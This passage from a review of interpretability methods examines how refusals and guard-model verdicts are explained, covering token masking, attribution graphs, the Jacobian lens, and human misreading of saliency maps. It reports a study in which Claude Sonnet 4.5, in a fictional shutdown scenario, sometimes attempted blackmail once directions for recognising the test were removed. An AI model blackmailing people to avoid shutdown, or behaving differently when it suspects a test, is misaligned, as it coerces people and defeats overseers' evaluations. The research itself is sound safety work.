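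The blocking experiment makes this much better evidence than the attention weights alone. However, the prompt told the models to answer "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic, so the result may partly reflect how they follow that instruction rather than how they refuse without one.

### Guard models that highlight words

Guard models are text filters such as Qwen3Guard. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one called LLaDA-Guard and used it to compare masking with attention. Most guard models process a text and then predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead compares how probable the text itself is under each label:

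s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

If s is positive, the guard flags the text. Its underlying model, LLaDA, learns to fill in gaps anywhere in a text and doesn't have to write from left to right. To explain a verdict, the researchers mask each token in turn and measure how much the score falls:

Δ_i = s − s(token i masked)

This model is trained on text with gaps, so masking should disrupt it less than it would disrupt an ordinary language model. But it needs more computation. At the guard's default settings, each score takes six passes, three for each label. Explaining the verdict on a 20-token prompt would take 21 scores, or 126 passes, although many of them can run in parallel.

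If a ranking of tokens is good, changing a few of the highest-ranked ones should make the prompt safe. Lek and colleagues tested this by masking those tokens, having LLaDA-Guard fill the gaps under the label "safe", and using another guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B, to check whether the new prompt was safe. In one example, a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" became one for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe". The study did not compare the highlighted words with words that people had marked.

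With the smallest budget for changes, masking made 37.6% of the prompts safe, compared with 21.3% when the researchers ranked the words by LLaDA-Guard's attention. With the largest budget, the figures were 60.7% and 53.0%. Ranking words by the attention of the twelve other guards they tested reached at most 52.1%. Most of the gap between masking and LLaDA-Guard's attention at the largest budget came from one collection of real chatbot conversations, where masking reached 55.0% and attention 44.8%. On XSTest, both reached 99.0%.

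Masking clearly found more useful words in this test, but the test favoured it somewhat. The attention method ranked words by the attention they received from the verdict position, and LLaDA-Guard does not normally base its verdict on that position. The success rate also depends on how well the guard fills the gaps and on Qwen3Guard's verdicts. The researchers ran masking only on LLaDA-Guard, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a standard guard model. They describe the rewriting as a proof of concept.

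Changing a larger piece of text can reveal influences that a map of words would miss. In 250 pairs, the researchers attached the same safe reply to a safe request and to an unsafe one, then asked each guard to judge only the reply. With the unsafe request, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42.4 percentage points and LLaDA-Guard's by 6.0. A map that colours only the reply could make words in the reply look responsible for an "unsafe" verdict that the request had caused.

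In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard model, LEG, to produce explanations. It has a shared network with two classifiers on top. One labels the whole prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other labels each word. The largest version has only 304 million parameters and takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt, including the explanation.

The word labels for training came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it twice about each prompt, once why the prompt was safe and once why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it reached the correct verdict both times, even though one of the questions assumed the wrong verdict, and kept only the words it listed in both answers. This produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

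They first judged the explanations by how well they matched such labels on new prompts. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of highlighted words that were correct with the share of correct words that were highlighted. LIME and SHAP are two older methods that explain a classifier by removing or masking words and measuring the change in its output:

| Test set | LEG | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
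| AEGIS2.0 | 79.6 | 45.9 | 31.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 75.8 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| ToxicChat | 66.0 | 21.5 | 17.7 |

This comparison doesn't show that LEG measures influence better. LEG was trained to pick the same words as GPT-4o-mini, while LIME and SHAP estimate which words affected a classifier. If a classifier flagged the Python question because of the word "Python", an accurate explanation would highlight "Python" and score lower as a result. One person also labelled 50 prompts from each test set, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many of the differences were about where a phrase ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

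The second test does concern influence. The researchers masked the words that LEG most confidently labelled unsafe and ran its prompt classifier again. On AEGIS2.0, the F1 score for detecting unsafe prompts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. They concluded that the explanations are faithful, meaning that the classifier relies on the highlighted words.

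The drop is evidence of influence, but they report no comparison with masking the same number of random words. Even with that comparison, the result would be hard to interpret, because masking "kill" in "How do I kill a person?" removes what makes the request harmful. Any competent classifier should then change its verdict, regardless of the explanation.

False alarms would be a harder test. The paper uses the Python question as an example of a safe prompt with an alarming word. The largest LEG model wrongly flagged 1.6% of the safe XSTest prompts when trained on WildGuardMix, but 22.0% when trained on AEGIS2.0. XSTest has no word labels, so the researchers used it to test only LEG's verdicts, not its explanations.

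### Tracing a refusal through features

Even a perfect ranking of the words does not show what happens between the prompt and the reply. Attribution graphs are meant to show this by tracing influence through intermediate concepts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

They first trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, with 30 million features across all layers. These resemble sparse autoencoder features, but they learn to imitate what the blocks compute, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs an activation. For each prompt, the researchers kept the original model's attention weights fixed and added error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. With these fixed, the direct input to a feature t is a sum over earlier features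 s, plus the errors and some constants:

input to t = Σ_s a_s w_st + errors

Here a_s is the activity of feature s and w_st is the strength of its connection to t. Each term is an arrow in the graph. The researchers then removed the weak arrows, examined texts that activate each feature, and grouped similar features by hand.

Such a sum can distinguish cases that an intensity score cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "harmful request" feature gets 3 from features for killing, 1 from features for how-to questions and −2.5 from features for software, for a total of 1.5. The terms show that the software context almost cancelled the effect of "kill", whereas an intensity map would show only a pale cell.

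Lindsey and colleagues' main refusal example was a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two creates a toxic gas, so Claude refused, although it would write an advertisement for either one alone. Removing either chemical from the request should end the refusal, so masking would give each one full credit, but it wouldn't show how the combination led to the refusal. They traced the graph back from the word "I", which usually begins Claude's refusals, and tested the graph by removing its key features from the real model and recording the new replies.

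They described the steps most clearly for a direct request for instructions to make a bomb. Features for bombs and weapons combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activated features for dangerous weapon requests. These and features for a user-assistant conversation led to features for harmful requests and refusals, and finally to "I".

Graphs for 200 other harmful prompts contained several dozen features that consistently influenced Claude's refusals. These features fell loosely into several groups, which the researchers took as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. The researchers also suggested that the model learns about separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects these kinds to a general "harmful request" feature. Feature sets trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features,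 which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

A different kind of refusal shows why it matters whether an arrow is positive or negative. When asked which sport a made-up person plays, Claude apologised that it didn't know. The graph suggested that "can't answer" features are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them. Artificially activating the "known answer" features made Claude name a seemingly random sport. So a model may decline because nothing suppressed a default, and there may be no alarming word to find. But these experiments needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

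The method has large gaps. The researchers estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. It also cannot explain why the model attended to particular tokens, because it takes the attention weights as given. In one case, Claude began to answer a disguised harmful request and stopped at the start of a new sentence. When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features with attention fixed, Claude mostly refused directly. When they let attention change as well, Claude kept complying, so the graph was missing the most important part of the mechanism.

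The graphs also contain only active features, so they cannot show why a refusal failed to start. This is a serious limitation when investigating why a model complied with a harmful request.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues searched two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal turns a refusal into an answer. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) cites work that traced earlier features which activate the refusal direction. Tracing those features could connect intensity maps with measures of influence, because it starts from the score that a refusal map displays and looks for what produced it.

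### Reading words out of activations

An intensity map can show only the concept the researcher chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead produces a list of words for each activation. It improves on the logit lens, which often gives unreadable results in earlier layers.

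The new lens first estimates how a small change in an activation at layer l affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. It averages this effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

J_l is a matrix that converts an activation from layer l into the form used at the final layer. The rest works as in the logit lens:

word scores = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

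The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Calculating the matrices takes many backward passes, but it only has to be done once per model. After that, reading an activation takes little compute. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

For the Python question, finding "murder" and "danger" in the list above the question mark would suggest that the model had misunderstood the request, while "terminal" and "command" would suggest that it had understood and might refuse for another reason. A harmfulness score could be low in the second case, but it would not show that the model had associated the question with terminals. Gurnee and colleagues report that after a model is trained as an assistant, safety concerns appear in the lens while the model is still processing the user's message.

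The method partly measures influence and partly measures intensity. Each word's direction, a row of W_U J_l, comes from an average influence on the output, but the reading depends on how strongly the current activation matches that direction, as in any intensity map. The word "danger" can therefore top the list even if danger did not affect this particular reply.

The researchers still had to intervene to find out whether a reading influenced the model's behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model often wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote this fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of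 180. Recognising the test therefore had some effect on the model's behaviour, but the model still declined to blackmail anyone in the great majority of runs.

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "toxic gas" would have to show up as separate words. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next word. The lens also doesn't identify which words of the prompt produced a reading, so a researcher would still have to test that separately, for example by swapping "kill" for "stop". Gurnee and colleagues caution that sufficiently automatic behaviour may bypass the representations the lens reads. If training has made the refusal of anything containing "kill" automatic enough, the lens might show nothing about danger before the model says "sorry".

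## How people read coloured maps

Intensity maps and influence maps look alike, so readers depend on the caption to tell them apart. Researchers and companies sometimes explain an intensity map by comparing it to a brain scan, which can make the map seem like evidence of influence.

### The brain-scan analogy

In *Announcing RepE Chat* (2024), a post about a public demo of Zou and colleagues' methods, the AI security company Gray Swan compares a grid of honesty scores to an MRI scan that highlights the brain areas responding to a stimulus. Gray Swan says such a display "can give insights into which concepts play a key role" in driving the model's behaviour in a given case. In a web introduction to their paper, Zou and colleagues similarly compare adjusting a model's internal vectors to targeted therapies for people.

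Even with the cautious word "insights", a claim about what drives a model's behaviour is causal, and the honesty scan in the post does not support it. The post's evidence of influence comes from steering. When asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "What I Know Is", a common misconception, even when the system prompt told it to be as truthful as possible. When Gray Swan strengthened the truthfulness direction, the model instead traced the name to a Hawaiian word for "quick". This is one example of a direction changing an answer, and it doesn't show that a red cell in an unaltered run had any effect.

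Such maps are still useful for choosing which cells to test first. Once a 96-layer model has processed the eight tokens of the Python question, computing a full map takes only 768 dot products, while patching every cell separately would take at least 768 more runs of the model.

A map can also show a trigger that nobody thought to test. Suppose a developer blames the word "kill" for a refusal, but the map is pale there and deep red over a line in the system prompt that forbids advice on "terminating" anything. The developer can delete that line and rerun the model within a minute to check whether it caused the refusal. Without the map, they might have spent days collecting harmless training examples that contain "kill".

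In some ways a language model is easier to study than a brain. As McCabe and Castel point out in *Seeing is believing* (2008), functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygenation, which is only indirect evidence of brain activity. Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, repeat the same run as often as they like and change one number at a time.

Activation maps differ from brain scans in how they get their meaning. A brain region can be located without interpreting it, so a psychologist who sees activity there has to argue that it reflects fear, for example. In an activation map, the researcher names the direction "honesty" or "harmfulness" before scoring the text. The inference from activity to concept is just as uncertain, but the label hides it, so readers are less likely to question it.

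Because the residual stream is a running sum, red cells in 20 consecutive layers may show a signal that one layer produced and the next 19 passed on. Layers also differ from brain regions in this way, so a reader who interprets the map like a brain scan can mistake that signal for a large part of the model at work.

Brain imaging is not a secure standard to borrow from either. Besides the dead salmon, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a study in which research groups analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results. It also explains that inferring a mental function from an active region is problematic because one neural system can serve several functions, a problem that activation maps share.

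### Reverse inference

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined this practice, known as reverse inference. Earlier studies show that a certain region tends to be active when people process language. A researcher sees activity in that region during a new task and concludes that the task involves language. The conclusion doesn't follow logically, because the region may be active for other reasons too. The activity can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

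P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

Here X is the mental process, Z is the activity, and P(X | Z) is the probability of the process given the activity.

Poldrack applied the rule to part of Broca's area, a region associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity in the region therefore multiplies the odds of language processing by about 2.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 69%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence.

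The same calculation works for a "harm" score. Suppose that the score is high for 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and that 1% of all prompts are harmful. Out of 10,000 prompts, the numbers would be:

| Prompts | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 prompts with a high score, about 8%, are harmful. A high score multiplies the odds of harm by 9, much stronger evidence than activity in Broca's area, but harmful prompts are so rare that most high scores still come from harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 90% of the high scores would come from harmful prompts. A direction that looks reliable in a balanced test can therefore be unreliable in everyday use. For even half of the high scores in everyday use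 to come from harmful prompts, the share of harmless prompts with a high score would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

People seldom examine maps of randomly chosen prompts, though. They are more likely to look at one after a refusal, which changes the calculation. Suppose the model refuses 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about half of the refused prompts are harmful. Many of the refused harmless prompts probably contain alarming words, and perhaps 60% of them have a high score, compared with 10% of harmless prompts overall. If 90% of the refused harmful prompts also score high, a high score raises the probability that a refused prompt is harmful only from 49% to 59%.

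Judging a score by its error rate on ordinary harmless prompts can make it look much more informative about refusals than it is. For example, when the harmless prompts came from XSTest, an alarm from Doda's last-token probe on Llama raised the odds that a prompt was harmful by a factor of only about 4.

These calculations concern whether the prompt is harmful, which a person can check by reading it. "The model treated the question as dangerous" is a claim about the model's processing, for which nobody has labels. To measure how often a high score accompanies such processing, a researcher would first have to establish by experiment which questions the model treated as dangerous.

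Poldrack suggested two ways to strengthen a reverse inference. The first is to measure more selectively. When he shrank the region from a cube 40 millimetres wide to one 4 millimetres wide, the factor rose from 1.7 to 4.5. For a refusal map, the equivalent might be a direction fitted on closely matched prompts. The second is to have independent reasons to expect the process, such as behavioural evidence. If the model answers the Python question when "stop" replaces "kill", it is more plausible that a high score over the original question is related to the verb.

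He wanted researchers to keep using reverse inference because he considered it useful for discovering new facts about how the brain works. Activation maps are also best used for discovery, provided that somebody then tests the resulting hypotheses.

### Images and wording

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether brain images convince readers regardless of what they show. If they do, a map that resembles a brain image might have the same effect.

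In their first experiment, McCabe and Castel had 156 students read three short invented news articles about brain research. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The articles made claims their data didn't justify. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, which is a reverse inference. Students rated the scientific reasoning higher when the article had a brain image than when it had a bar graph or no picture, although the image only repeated information from the text.

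A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with colourful topographical maps of brain activity to check whether visual complexity explained the result. Articles with brain images again got higher ratings, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only by a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which McCabe and Castel describe as small to medium.

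Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment ten times with a total of 1,971 people. They chose it because it had produced the largest effect. Four of the ten results were slightly negative, and only one positive result, from 68 members of the public, was significant at the 5% level. When they pooled their data with the original results, the image raised agreement by an average of 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. They concluded that a brain image has little to no influence.

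The replications are much stronger evidence than the original study, but they leave some versions of the question open. All ten used the same article, whose text discusses brain scans. Michael and colleagues suggest that this text may already have swayed readers, leaving little for the image to add. The replications also didn't repeat the comparison with bar graphs. *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* describes the research on brain images as mixed. Michael and colleagues cite studies that found little or no independent effect of brain images on jurors' verdicts, while *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* calls the results on jurors divided.

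There is better evidence that wording affects how people judge explanations. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also mentioned irrelevant neuroscience, for example that brain scans pointed to "frontal lobe brain circuitry". Novices and students found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found the good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

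Michael and colleagues repeated this study too, in five experiments with 797 people who rated only bad explanations. In the combined new and original data, the neuroscience wording raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). As a share of the scale, that is nearly three times the effect of the brain image. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, follow-up work found that the effect did not depend on the length of the explanation or on jargon.

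In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues tested 430 people online. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, mainly among people with less expertise. Väth and colleagues also cite a review of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. But the results vary between examples. When the team gave a single example to 887 students over many years, the students preferred the good explanation without neuroscience.

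These experiments concerned brains, so they can only suggest how people might react to explanations of language models. But some explanations of refusals closely resemble the bad ones in Weisberg and colleagues' study. For example, "The model refused because its refusal direction was highly active at layer 12" sounds like it describes a mechanism, but if the direction mainly tracks upcoming refusals, it only means that the model's activations looked as they usually do before a refusal. Terms such as "neural activity" and "scan" could make that restatement more satisfying but no more informative.

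### How people interpret highlighted words

Readers may misjudge what the colours show even when a map is accurate and its caption is clear. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, using sentences from online reviews. They told 50 crowdworkers that redder words had more influence on a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw 150 sentences and rated how important one word in each had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

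The colours were random, so important-looking words were no more likely to be red than others. This made it possible to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. If people had relied on colour alone, nothing else about the word or sentence would have affected their ratings.

In the study by Schuff and colleagues, colour had by far the largest effect on how important readers rated a word, so they mostly understood the display. But they also gave higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings and to longer words, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose as they worked through the 150 examples. Schuff and colleagues think that readers partly answered an easier question, how important the word would be to themselves.

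Some participants' comments support this. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Another saw a faintly coloured surname and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name", although a faint colour meant a small influence rather than none.

A second study, with 25 people, used German sentences and a fact-checking task. A third, with 60 people, used English reviews again, but with real attributions from integrated gradients instead of random colours. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Emotional meaning had an effect in the first study but not the third, and the second did not test it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later found the word-length effect again in Wikipedia texts, with both random colours and SHAP values.

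These habits could lead people to misread a refusal map of the Python question. "Process" has seven letters and "kill" has four, so at equal intensity "process" gets 75% more colour. "Kill" has a stronger negative meaning, which might bias the reader towards it instead. The most serious problem is that readers may ignore a red question mark or chat-format marker at the end of the prompt because punctuation seems unimportant. Refusals are often easiest to detect there, so these readers could miss the most informative cell on the map.

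Schuff and colleagues also tried replacing the colour with a small bar for each word. All the bars had the same width, and the effect of word length disappeared. Another display adjusted the colours to compensate for the predicted errors, which removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither display stopped people from judging a word by its rank within the sentence. On a refusal map, "kill" may therefore seem less important when another token is even redder, although its own score is unchanged.

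All these participants judged displays presented as showing importance. A reader who assumes an intensity map also shows importance has misunderstood it, even if word length and punctuation don't affect their reading.

Finding a model's hidden flaw is harder than judging the importance of one word. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on data with planted cues, so they could verify which models relied on a cue. They then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, rankings of the training examples behind a prediction, and methods that relate activations to human concepts. None was effective at detecting reliance on a cue the user didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution could also wrongly suggest that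 a model relied on a cue.

This limits the argument that maps can reveal surprising triggers. A forbidden word in a system prompt is easy to spot once it turns red. But suppose a model tends to refuse very short requests because many harmful prompts in its training were short. No word in the Python question represents its length, but the map would still have a brightest word, probably "kill", and a reader would have no reason to look further.

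*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more optimistic response to Adebayo and colleagues. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" at detecting unknown cues, and the paper proposes a way to measure how well each type of explanation detects them. Such a score can help researchers choose a method, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice the cue in a single map.

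None of these studies tested activation maps of refusals, and none tested people who review safety decisions. Experienced reviewers might do better than crowdworkers, or they might be quicker to see what they expect. To find out, researchers could give reviewers refused prompts with a real map, a map made from a random direction, or no map. The reviewers would predict which change of wording would make the model answer, and the researchers would run the model to check. If the real maps didn't improve the predictions, they would be of little use to reviewers for this purpose, even if reviewers found them convincing.

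### Two captions for the Python question

Suppose that a researcher publishes a layer-12 map of "How do I kill a Python process?" that is red over "kill" and over the last post-instruction token. A caption that overclaims might read:

> The model's danger centre lights up at "kill", showing that it mistook the question for a threat and decided to refuse.

The term "danger centre" makes a direction that the researcher fitted sound like a part of the model that deals with danger. The cell over "kill" can't show a misunderstanding, because the model hasn't processed "Python" at that point. The map also doesn't test the caption's claim that the high score caused the refusal.

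Now suppose that the researcher has also scored a sample of ordinary harmless prompts and run the question 100 times with each of two verbs. With invented results, a caption that this evidence supports might read:

> The colours show the dot product of each token's activation with the layer-12 refusal direction, which we fitted on harmful and harmless prompts. The highest scores are at "kill" and at the last token before the reply, where 10% of ordinary harmless prompts score at least as high. The model refused this question in 60 of 100 runs, and in 5 of 100 when we replaced "kill" with "stop". We did not test whether the activity at either token contributed to the refusals.

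The last sentence matters because the map and the two refusal rates seem to confirm each other. Changing the verb shows that "kill" made refusals more likely, but not that it did so through the red cells. If a patching test showed that the refusal score at the last token contributed to the refusals, the caption could include that result, but it still couldn't make the same claim about the cell over "kill".
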